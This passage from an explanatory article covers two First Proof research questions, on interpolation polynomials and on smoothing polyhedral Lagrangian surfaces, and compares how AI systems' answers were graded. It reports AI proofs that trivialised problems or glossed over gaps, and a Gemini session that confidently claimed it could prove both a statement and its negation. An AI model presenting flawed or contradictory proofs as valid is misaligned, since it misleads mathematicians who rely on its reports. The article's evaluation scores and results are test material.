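This last part depends on the conditions on λ. If one of the labels were 1, reducing it would create a second vacancy, and different states could become the same. With exactly one vacancy, the factor between F*_η and F*_η⁻ is the same E that appears in the probability of the bell. Because the labels are all different, there is at most one way to pair the balls between two given rows.

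### Repeated labels and unequal sites

The paper of February 2026 proves the theorem for every partition. If two neighbouring labels merge, for example if every 3 becomes a 2, the particles still follow the same rules, and the stationary probability of each merged state is the sum of the probabilities of the states combined into it. Ben Dali and Williams prove a matching identity for the polynomials at q = 1. Any partition with a part equal to 0 can then be obtained from a restricted one by merging labels. If no part is 0, they first subtract the smallest part from all of them.

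They also calculate how often each site is occupied. For a single particle on n sites, the probability of finding it at site i is proportional to xᵢ − tⁱ⁻¹/tⁿ⁻¹. With three sites, t = 1/2 and every xᵢ equal to 5, these probabilities are 1/8, 3/8 and 1/2. In the t-PushTASEP they would all be 1/3. The probabilities differ because the vacancy always returns through site 1, so the sites are no longer equivalent under rotation.

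This loss of symmetry is one reason the ordinary exclusion process has no straightforward counterpart here. Another is that the interpolation polynomials are not always positive when q and all the variables are 1. Ben Dali and Williams suggest looking for algebraic equations that characterise the F*_μ and reduce to the known equations for ASEP polynomials in the highest degree. Ben Dali (2026) presented the chain at a conference in July as an application of signed multiline queues. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no further paper on it.

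### Trivial answers and a solved problem

Williams reports that the best answers in the organisers' test used Metropolis–Hastings. Some replaced F*_μ in the transition probabilities with the formula from signed multiline queues. She counts this as trivial too, because the formula is only another way to write the same polynomials.

A computer could not have caught this mistake by checking the stationary distribution, because these chains have the right one. The condition concerns how a chain is described, and with two sites, a trivial description and a nontrivial one can give the same chain. A grader therefore has to read the construction and judge whether it explains where the probabilities come from.

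Other answers replaced the interpolation polynomials with ordinary ones and gave the t-PushTASEP as the solution. *A First Proof Sprint* does the same, and wrongly treats the ratios F*_μ/P*_λ and F_μ/P_λ as equal. For two sites with x₁ = x₂ = 3 and t = 1/2, the ordinary ratio for (2, 0) is x₁/(x₁ + x₂) = 1/2, while the correct value is 1/3. The paper still lists Question 3 among the problems whose proofs passed all its checks.

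Some later systems check for this kind of error separately. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe one in *RMA*, a research agent that checks whether a proof relies on an interpretation that makes the problem trivial. They note that a proof can fail this check even if it has no internal errors.

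## Question 8, Mohammed Abouzaid: smoothing surfaces built from flat pieces

Question 8 concerns surfaces in four-dimensional space made of flat polygons. Each polygon is Lagrangian, a condition that comes from the geometry of position and momentum. The question is whether, if exactly four polygons meet at every vertex, one can round off the edges and vertices while keeping the surface Lagrangian throughout. Abouzaid proved that one always can. In the organisers' test, the best AI answers rounded each vertex correctly but made mistakes joining the rounded parts together.

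### Position, momentum and area

A particle on a line has a position q and a momentum p, so its state is a point in a plane. The state of two particles consists of four numbers, q₁, q₂, p₁ and p₂. The symplectic form ω on this four-dimensional space assigns a number ω(u, v) to each pair of vectors u and v. This number is the sum of the signed areas of two projections of the parallelogram that u and v span, one onto the (p₁, q₁)-plane and the other onto the (p₂, q₂)-plane.

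A plane is Lagrangian if ω(u, v) = 0 for all u and v in it. The plane of all positions, where p₁ = p₂ = 0, is Lagrangian because both projections have zero area, but the (p₁, q₁)-plane is not. A smooth surface is Lagrangian if all its tangent planes are. For example, if f(q₁, q₂) is a smooth function, the points with p₁ = ∂f/∂q₁ and p₂ = ∂f/∂q₂ form a Lagrangian surface. The form ω vanishes on it because differentiating f with respect to q₁ and q₂ gives the same result in either order.

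In mechanics, an energy function H moves every point, changing q at the rate ∂H/∂p and p at the rate −∂H/∂q. This motion preserves ω, so it carries Lagrangian surfaces to Lagrangian surfaces. A Hamiltonian isotopy is a deformation produced by such a motion, where H may change over time. Some deformations through Lagrangian surfaces are not Hamiltonian isotopies. In the plane, for example, every curve is Lagrangian, so a circle can shrink through Lagrangian curves, but no Hamiltonian isotopy can shrink it because the enclosed area must stay the same. *Surgery and Invariants of Lagrangian Surfaces* (2013) describes deformations through Lagrangian surfaces as a middle ground between deformations that preserve ω and arbitrary smooth ones.

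### Why build Lagrangian surfaces from polygons

A computer can store a polyhedral surface exactly, as a list of vertices and faces. Checking that a face is Lagrangian takes one equation, ω(u, v) = 0, where u and v are two adjacent edges. Alfieri and Novak (2026), in *Research Report*, give an example that ChatGPT suggested, the product of a polygon in the (p₁, q₁)-plane and a polygon in the (p₂, q₂)-plane. If both polygons are squares, the product is a torus with 16 vertices and 16 faces, with four faces meeting at every vertex. This torus is easy to smooth by rounding each square while preserving its area, but most polyhedral Lagrangian surfaces are not products.

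Earlier work mainly went from smooth surfaces to polyhedral ones. Jauberteau, Rollin and Tapie (2018), in *Discrete geometry and isotropic surfaces*, wanted to simulate the evolution of Lagrangian surfaces on a computer, but had hardly any polyhedral examples to start from. They proved that every smoothly immersed Lagrangian torus has polyhedral Lagrangian approximations, though these may fail to be locally one-to-one along some curves. They also wrote a program, DMMF, that deforms a quadrilateral mesh towards a Lagrangian one. Rollin (2020), in *Polyhedral approximation by Lagrangian and isotropic tori*, removed the defect along curves and showed that the directions of the faces can also be close to those of the smooth torus. Many basic questions in the polyhedral theory remained open, such as whether every smooth symplectic manifold has a triangulation suited to its symplectic form.

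Jauberteau and colleagues also posed the converse problem of finding a smooth Lagrangian surface near a given polyhedral one. The answer to Question 8 solves it when four faces meet at every vertex. This does not cover most of their examples, which have a four-sided pyramid on each quadrilateral of a grid. Four triangles meet at the top of each pyramid, but eight meet at each grid point.

The result supports the computer experiments Abouzaid has in mind for his paper, which still appears to be unpublished as of early December 2026. If a computer finds a polyhedral surface of this type, there are smooth Lagrangian surfaces arbitrarily close to it. Jauberteau and colleagues had suggested a similar use for polyhedral tori, which they hoped would help with the conjecture, still open in 2018, that Hamiltonian isotopies can turn every Lagrangian torus in four-dimensional space into one of two known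 types.

### What a vertex looks like

The released solution, which Abouzaid and colleagues print in full, starts with a single vertex. Let e₁, e₂, e₃ and e₄ be vectors along its edges, in cyclic order. Each pair of neighbouring edges spans a Lagrangian face, so ω is zero on that pair, and only ω(e₁, e₃) and ω(e₂, e₄) can be nonzero.

In four dimensions, ω cannot vanish on every pair from three linearly independent vectors. If only three faces met at a vertex, every two edges would share a face, and ω vanishes on each face. All three edges would then lie in one plane, and the vertex would be flat. So four is the smallest number of faces that can form a non-flat vertex.

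If ω(e₁, e₃) and ω(e₂, e₄) are both nonzero, rescaling the vectors makes each value 1 or −1. A linear change of coordinates that preserves ω then sends e₁ and e₃ to the positive axes of the (p₁, q₁)-plane, and e₂ and e₄ to those of the (p₂, q₂)-plane. The vertex becomes a product of two right-angled corners, like the vertices in the example with two squares. With ChatGPT's help, Alfieri and Novak had described these vertices by a continuous parameter and a sign, but the change of coordinates shows that they are all equivalent.

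Lemma 1 of the released solution states this for every vertex that does not lie in a plane, which is not quite right, because ω(e₁, e₃) is zero if e₁ and e₃ point in opposite directions. The surface near the vertex is then a sheet folded along a straight line, and the other two edges are just lines drawn on its flat halves. This gap does not affect the theorem, because the proof's treatment of edges covers any fold along a line. The AI proof that Feng and colleagues print handles this "crease vertex" as a separate case. *A First Proof Sprint* avoids the case by assuming that neighbouring faces are distinct.

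With more faces, there could also be a topological obstacle. A small sphere around a vertex meets the surface in a closed curve with one arc for each face. If this curve is a trefoil knot, for example, no smooth surface can replace the vertex. Alfieri and Novak point out that a knot needs at least six straight pieces, so the curve cannot be knotted when there are only four or five faces.

### Rounding a corner with a function

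The proof describes smoothings by functions, and a single corner in the plane shows how. Turned by 45 degrees, a right-angled corner is the graph of |s|, which is the derivative of

F(s) = s|s|/2.

F is not smooth (infinitely differentiable), because its second derivative jumps from −1 to 1 at s = 0. A smoothing function is a function f that makes F + f smooth. The graph of the derivative of F + f, which is F′ + f′, is then a smooth curve that is close to the corner if f′ is small.

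To construct such a function, let χ be a smooth function that is 1 near s = 0 and 0 outside the interval from −ε to ε, and let f = −χF. Then F + f = (1 − χ)F, which is smooth because it is zero near s = 0, the only point where F is not smooth. The new curve is flat near s = 0, then rises slightly above the corner's arms before joining them. Since f is zero at both ends of the interval, f′ integrates to zero, so the curve gains as much area as it loses, as a Hamiltonian isotopy requires. The derivative f′ is at most a constant times ε, since F is at most ε²/2 on the interval and the slope of χ is about 1/ε.

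A vertex works the same way in two variables. Near it, the surface is the graph of the gradient of F(s₁) + F(s₂), and smoothing functions correspond to the smooth Lagrangian surfaces that are graphs over the same plane. Adding a constant to the function does not change the surface.

An average of smoothing functions is also a smoothing function, even if the weights vary smoothly from point to point, as long as they add up to 1. For two smoothing functions f and g with weights a and b, F + af + bg equals a(F + f) + b(F + g), which is smooth. But half a smoothing function is not a smoothing function, because it removes only half of the jump in the second derivative. Scaling down a large smoothing function therefore doesn't produce a small one, which is why the construction with ε is necessary.

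### One family of planes for the whole surface

Treating a corner as a graph requires a direction in which to measure height. For a corner in the plane, any direction that points between the two arms works, because each line in that direction meets the corner exactly once. At a vertex in four dimensions, a Lagrangian plane replaces this direction. Different vertices generally need different planes, so functions defined near one vertex do not automatically match those near another.

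Abouzaid solves this by choosing a gradually varying Lagrangian plane L_z for every point z of the surface K. Near each vertex, the planes are all parallel. Along an edge, K is the product of a line and a corner, and the suitable planes are essentially given by the directions between the corner's arms. These directions form an interval, so Abouzaid can always turn the plane chosen at one end of the edge into the plane chosen at the other. Within a face, L_z only has to be transverse to the face. The space of such Lagrangian planes is contractible, so a choice along the boundary of the face extends to its interior. The planes stay parallel directly across an edge, so smoothness means the same thing on both sides.

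Close enough to K, each point lies on exactly one of these planes, so a smoothing function on all of K with small enough derivatives defines a smooth Lagrangian surface near K. To find such a function, Abouzaid takes small smoothing functions near every vertex, edge and face and averages them. These functions do not have to agree where they overlap, because their average is again a smoothing function.

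Repeating this with ever smaller functions f₁, f₂, … gives a sequence of smooth Lagrangian surfaces that converges to K. The averages (1 − t)fᵢ + tfᵢ₊₁, with t going from 0 to 1, connect each surface to the next. This motion is Hamiltonian because the difference fᵢ₊₁ − fᵢ is defined on all of K and can serve as the motion's energy function. Joining these motions and smoothing the transitions between them gives the required isotopy.

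### Gluing errors in the organisers' test

The two best answers in the organisers' test smoothed each vertex with essentially the same linear algebra as the released solution, then tried to glue the local smoothings together. Abouzaid says it was clear from the start that the gluing had a gap. The answers changed coordinates to put each vertex and edge into a standard position, but did not discuss whether these changes were compatible.

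He had to read one answer carefully to find its exact error. That answer, from the prompt that allowed web search, claimed that one can choose disjoint neighbourhoods of the edges and the vertices, which is impossible because every edge ends at a vertex. In the other answer, smoothing the vertices changed the shape of the surface near the edges, so the method for smoothing edges no longer applied.

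Abouzaid thinks both answers can be repaired, but at the cost of long calculations with changes of coordinates.

Alfieri and Novak, at the University of Georgia, spent the week before the answers came out working on the question. One team worked with ChatGPT 5.2 while another checked its arguments. The checkers rejected ChatGPT's first argument as nonsense and wrote their own to smooth the edges away from the vertices. The next step was to cut out a small ball around each vertex and fill the hole with a smooth Lagrangian disc. This required two invariants of the curve around the hole, but they ran out of time to check the values ChatGPT gave. ChatGPT's conjecture also allowed for vertices with four faces that cannot be smoothed, but the product of corners shows that there are none.

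Their colleague Gordana Matić asked Gemini in one conversation to prove that the answer is yes and in another to prove that it is no. Both times, Gemini's replies sounded confident that it could provide a valid proof.

### Aletheia's proof and its seven reviewers

Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia produced two answers. The proof that Feng and colleagues print deals directly with the compatibility problem along the edges. It first replaces each vertex with a product of two rounded corners, each of which gains as much area as it loses. The rounded curves at the two ends of an edge may then differ. Since both curves enclose zero net area with the same corner, an area-preserving motion of the plane turns one into the other. The proof applies this motion gradually along the edge. This alone would make ω nonzero, so the proof also shifts the surface by −H in a fourth direction, where H is the energy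 function of the motion. The two contributions to ω cancel.

Three outside specialists in symplectic geometry accepted Aletheia's second answer before the deadline, but a mathematician at Google had doubts. In the end, four specialists and three mathematicians from neighbouring fields gave an opinion. Five considered the proof correct, while one specialist and one of the other mathematicians considered it incomplete. None found an error, but most found the steps on the edges and the final isotopy vague. They disagreed mainly on whether such a proof counts as "publishable after minor revisions", the standard Feng and colleagues had adopted.

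Three experts had also accepted the first answer after a quick look. On closer reading, they found gaps in important places, and Feng and colleagues downgraded it to inadequate. Both this and Abouzaid's search for the error show how easy it is to miss a flaw in a gluing argument on a quick check. Question 8 was not among the five questions that OpenAI thought it had likely answered correctly.

### A proof designed to generalise

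Abouzaid wanted a proof that experts could easily extend to other symplectic manifolds, in any dimension. Gluing surfaces together becomes harder as the dimension grows. For example, a three-dimensional polyhedral Lagrangian in six-dimensional space can be creased along two-dimensional faces as well as edges, and the smoothings would have to match wherever creases of different dimensions meet. Averaging functions works the same way for creases of every dimension, as long as the Lagrangian is locally a graph and one can choose the transverse planes consistently.

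## How AI systems answered the ten questions

The ten questions have no official scores. The organisers tested two public systems just before the release and got good answers to two questions. OpenAI then reported at least five correct answers for one of its models, Google DeepMind reported six for its agent Aletheia, and a Georgia Tech group reported eight for its own agent. These three groups worked under different conditions and relied on different judges.

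### The organisers' test, 4 and 5 February

The organisers gave the questions to Gemini 3.0 Deep Think and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, using two prompts. Both prompts told the system that the question had an answer and asked for a proof that met the standards of the mathematical literature. One added that the answer might not be on the internet, and the other told the system to reason without searching the web. To keep the protocol clear, Abouzaid and colleagues sent no follow-up messages and did not repeat queries, although they expected more interaction to produce better answers.

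Each contributor then commented on the best answers to their own question. Kolda judged the best answer to Question 10 correct, and Kileel called the best answer to Question 9 essentially correct. The best answer to Question 5 had the right definition and theorem but an incomplete proof. The best answers to the other seven questions all failed, though Abouzaid thought those to Question 8 could be repaired.

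It took an expert to identify even the two successes. For Question 9, other runs produced the opposite conclusion, so a user would have had to know which answer to trust.

Two out of ten is also a poor estimate of how often these systems can answer research questions. The organisers considered ten questions too few for a benchmark. They had tested the systems on about 20 candidate questions, partly to find the limit of what the systems could solve.

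### OpenAI's internal model, 14 February

OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten questions and published its attempts at midnight Pacific time at the start of 14 February, just after the organisers' deadline. The model was still in training, so the attempts came from several versions of it. According to OpenAI researcher James R. Lee, it solved Questions 9 and 10 on the first weekend and at least three more as training continued.

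On 20 February, after feedback from experts, OpenAI said its attempts at Questions 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10 had a high chance of being correct. It withdrew its earlier claim about Question 2. Several other attempts were still under review.

OpenAI described the human supervision as limited, but people sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts. When experts found part of a proof hard to check, they asked the model to expand or clarify it. People also arranged exchanges between the model and ChatGPT for verification, formatting and style, and for some questions they chose the best of a few attempts. OpenAI acknowledged that the process was not as clean as it would like in a controlled evaluation.

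Under the stricter standard on the organisers' website, a system was not supposed to rely on people for any mathematical idea or for help in isolating the core of the problem. Suggesting that the model retry a strategy arguably breaks this rule, because a person has to judge which strategies are promising. The organisers had asked participants to share complete transcripts, but OpenAI published an appendix of prompts and examples meant to simulate its exchanges with the model, so it is hard to tell how much the suggestions helped. This uncertainty doesn't affect whether the proofs are correct, but it makes them weaker evidence of what the model can do alone.

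### Aletheia, 13 February

Google DeepMind's team took the rule about autonomy more literally. Feng and colleagues copied the questions unchanged from the organisers' file into Aletheia, which runs on Gemini, and nobody intervened until the final answers were ready. Gemini 3 Deep Think used a fixed prompt to check each answer, reject or revise it if necessary, and write it up. It rejected one answer to Question 3 and revised one answer to each of Questions 5 and 7.

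The team ran Aletheia on two base models. Version A used the February 2026 model behind Gemini 3 Deep Think, and version B used a Gemini model from January. Both versions answered Questions 2, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10. For the other four, they either reported finding no solution or returned nothing in time. Feng and colleagues designed Aletheia to hold back doubtful answers because they think many mathematicians have little time to check proofs and would prefer fewer, more reliable answers.

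At least two academic mathematicians, some of them partly affiliated with Google, assessed the answers to each question. They counted an answer as correct if it was publishable after minor revisions. For Questions 2, 5, 7, 9 and 10, all the assessors accepted at least one answer. The votes were three out of three for Question 7, four out of four for Question 9 and two out of two for Question 10. For Questions 2 and 5, the paper gives four out of four in its summary table but three out of three in its text. Five of the seven people consulted on Question 8 accepted version B's answer.

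The total of six is based on the better answer to each question. Version A alone would have scored four and version B alone five. Feng and colleagues chose the preferred answers themselves and admit that this drew on their own expertise, so Aletheia produced the proofs autonomously but did not choose between them.

Feng and colleagues emailed the answers to the organisers at 11:07 pm Pacific time on 13 February, 52 minutes before the deadline, to show that the released solutions had not helped produce them. One file was mislabelled, so the email left out version A's answer to Question 10. This doesn't affect the total, because the email included version B's answer, which the experts also accepted. Feng and colleagues published the answers on 18 February, and Abouzaid confirmed that the answers had existed before the deadline.

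Two members of the team, Aryan Mokhtari and David Woodruff, also solved Question 10 with the public version of Gemini 3 Deep Think. They sampled several outputs and combined the best parts by hand. This method used much less computation than Aletheia but was not autonomous.

| Question | Best answer in the organisers' test | OpenAI's own assessment | Aletheia A | Aletheia B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
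| 1 | Relied on an unproved sketch | Not claimed | No answer | No answer |
| 2 | Failed at the key step | Claim withdrawn | Correct | Correct |
| 3 | Trivial construction | Not claimed | No answer | No answer |
| 4 | Incorrect | Likely correct | No answer | No answer |
| 5 | Right theorem, incomplete proof | Likely correct | Correct | Misread the question |
| 6 | No proof | Likely correct | No answer | No answer |
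| 7 | Right answer, false lemma | Not claimed | Critically flawed | Correct |
| 8 | Error in joining the pieces | Not claimed | Inadequate | Correct (5 of 7 votes) |
| 9 | Essentially correct | Likely correct | Correct | Correct |
| 10 | Correct | Likely correct | Correct | Correct |
| Total | 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

### Georgia Tech's Research Math Agents

The highest total comes from a later run of Research Math Agents (RMA), a system built at the Georgia Institute of Technology. It used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for the February questions. Several copies of the model draft a proof, look for gaps and repair them over multiple rounds, and a shared memory stores the results.

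Zhao and colleagues recruited and paid mathematicians to judge the answers. At least three people read each one without knowing which system had produced it. An answer counted as correct or incorrect only if all its readers agreed, and as inconclusive otherwise. By this rule, RMA had eight correct answers, one inconclusive and one incorrect.

The paper gives only these totals and does not identify the two questions RMA failed to solve. RMA probably solved Question 6, because the paper's main example is a problem on which RMA passed the expert checks with a better bound than OpenAI's and Aletheia returned nothing. Neither OpenAI nor Aletheia claimed to have solved Question 1 or Question 3, so unless those are the two RMA failed, it solved at least one question that neither of the others had.

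The same experts also judged the answers from OpenAI's model, which Zhao and colleagues call GPT-5.2R, and from Aletheia, along with three simpler baselines.

| System | Correct | Inconclusive | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMA with Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Aletheia (six answers) | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI's internal model | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 0 | 0 | 10 |
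| Gemini Deep Research | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Claude Opus 4.6 answered none of the questions correctly on its own, which fits the organisers' expectation that a single attempt understates what a model can do. Zhao and colleagues attribute RMA's gains to how its parts work together rather than to any one of them. They also used a newer Claude model to compare RMA with a plain loop of criticism and revision, on the same budget, on the ten problems of the second batch, released in June. RMA passed eight of these problems and the plain loop passed four.

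The blind comparison is a strength of this study, but the panel was small. Ten mathematicians judged the ten questions, and each question had at least three readers, so each mathematician judged at least three questions on average, in fields with little in common. They could decline problems outside their expertise, but some were probably not specialists in the exact topics they judged.

### Single questions and Lean proofs

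Other groups worked on one or two questions. The coding company Cursor obtained a better constant for Question 6 than Spielman or OpenAI did. Wolz and Althöfer tried Questions 1 and 6 with public chatbots.

The group frenzymath translated OpenAI's proofs for Questions 4 and 6 into Lean, so their correctness no longer depends on expert opinion. These questions are about polynomials and matrices, which are easier to express in Lean than the objects in Question 5 or Question 8. OpenAI's other three claims, for Questions 5, 9 and 10, still depend on readers' judgement.

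### Why the totals cannot simply be compared

The organisers graded none of the answers from the February round, and Nature notes that nobody could independently check whether the systems had received human help. The totals therefore depend on the judges and rules each group chose.

Aletheia's total depends on the rule for counting an answer as correct. Feng and colleagues required only that most experts accept it, which gives six correct answers. If they had required unanimity, as Zhao and colleagues did, the split vote on Question 8 would have left five correct and one inconclusive, the same result the Georgia Tech panel found. The two groups of experts may therefore have agreed about the mathematics.

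OpenAI considered at least five of its attempts likely correct, but the panel unanimously accepted only three. The same explanation may account for part of this difference, though the difference is larger here. An inconclusive verdict does not mean that the proof is wrong, because it can mean a gap that looks repairable, an ambiguity or a disagreement among the readers.

The number of correct answers also doesn't show how many wrong ones a reader has to sort through. Aletheia's two versions produced 12 answers, and the experts accepted nine. OpenAI published ten attempts and stood by five. Someone who has to check every proof may prefer a system that answers fewer questions but is more often right.

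The date of a run also matters, because the solutions have been public since 13 February. Zhao and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6, whose training data ends in August 2025, before the questions came out. A person reviewed every web page that RMA requested and blocked any that revealed a solution. The system also could not open its own stored solutions.

These measures protect against leaks to the model, but RMA's designers could by then read the solutions and the contributors' comments on typical mistakes. For example, RMA's rules forbid it to simplify the problem, which the systems in the organisers' test had done on Questions 2 and 3. Zhao and colleagues say that they did not tune RMA's settings on the test problems. Even so, a system designed after the answers came out had an advantage over those of OpenAI and Google.

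The groups also had access to different models. The organisers tested models that mathematicians could use at the time, while OpenAI tested one that was unavailable outside the company. Scientific American later described the February results as mixed, with the companies' internal efforts "vastly outperforming their public models". The groups also did not report their computing use in a common form. Feng and colleagues, for example, give Aletheia's only as multiples of the computation used on an earlier problem.

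Some early press coverage appeared before most of the checking was done. On 14 February, Howlett (2026) wrote in *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that AI was not about to replace mathematicians. Aletheia's answers became public four days later. By the two companies' own assessments, their systems together solved eight questions, all except 1 and 3.

### The second and third batches

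For the second batch, in June 2026, the organisers ran all the tests themselves. They accepted only systems that used publicly available models, and they published the code and logs. Each system had one attempt at ten new problems, with a limit of 24 hours. Thirty specialists refereed the answers without knowing which system had written them. Abouzaid and colleagues also defined "minor revisions", a phrase that readers of Aletheia's answer to Question 8 had disagreed about. A referee had to be confident enough in the fix not to need to see it. Four systems took part, and seven of the ten problems received a passing answer from at least one of them. The best system got six or seven "basically right", according to Scientific American. A full run cost from $117 for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to $4,799 for a system from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). For the third batch, in October, referees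 scored each answer from −1 to 1, and an average of at least 0.5 counted as correct. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that ProofCouncil, an agent whose developers are mainly at ETH Zurich, got nine of the ten problems right and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got seven. Three other systems, MerLean, Siege and Humanize, got four, three and none. GPT-6 Astra solved the one problem that ProofCouncil missed, so every problem had at least one correct answer.
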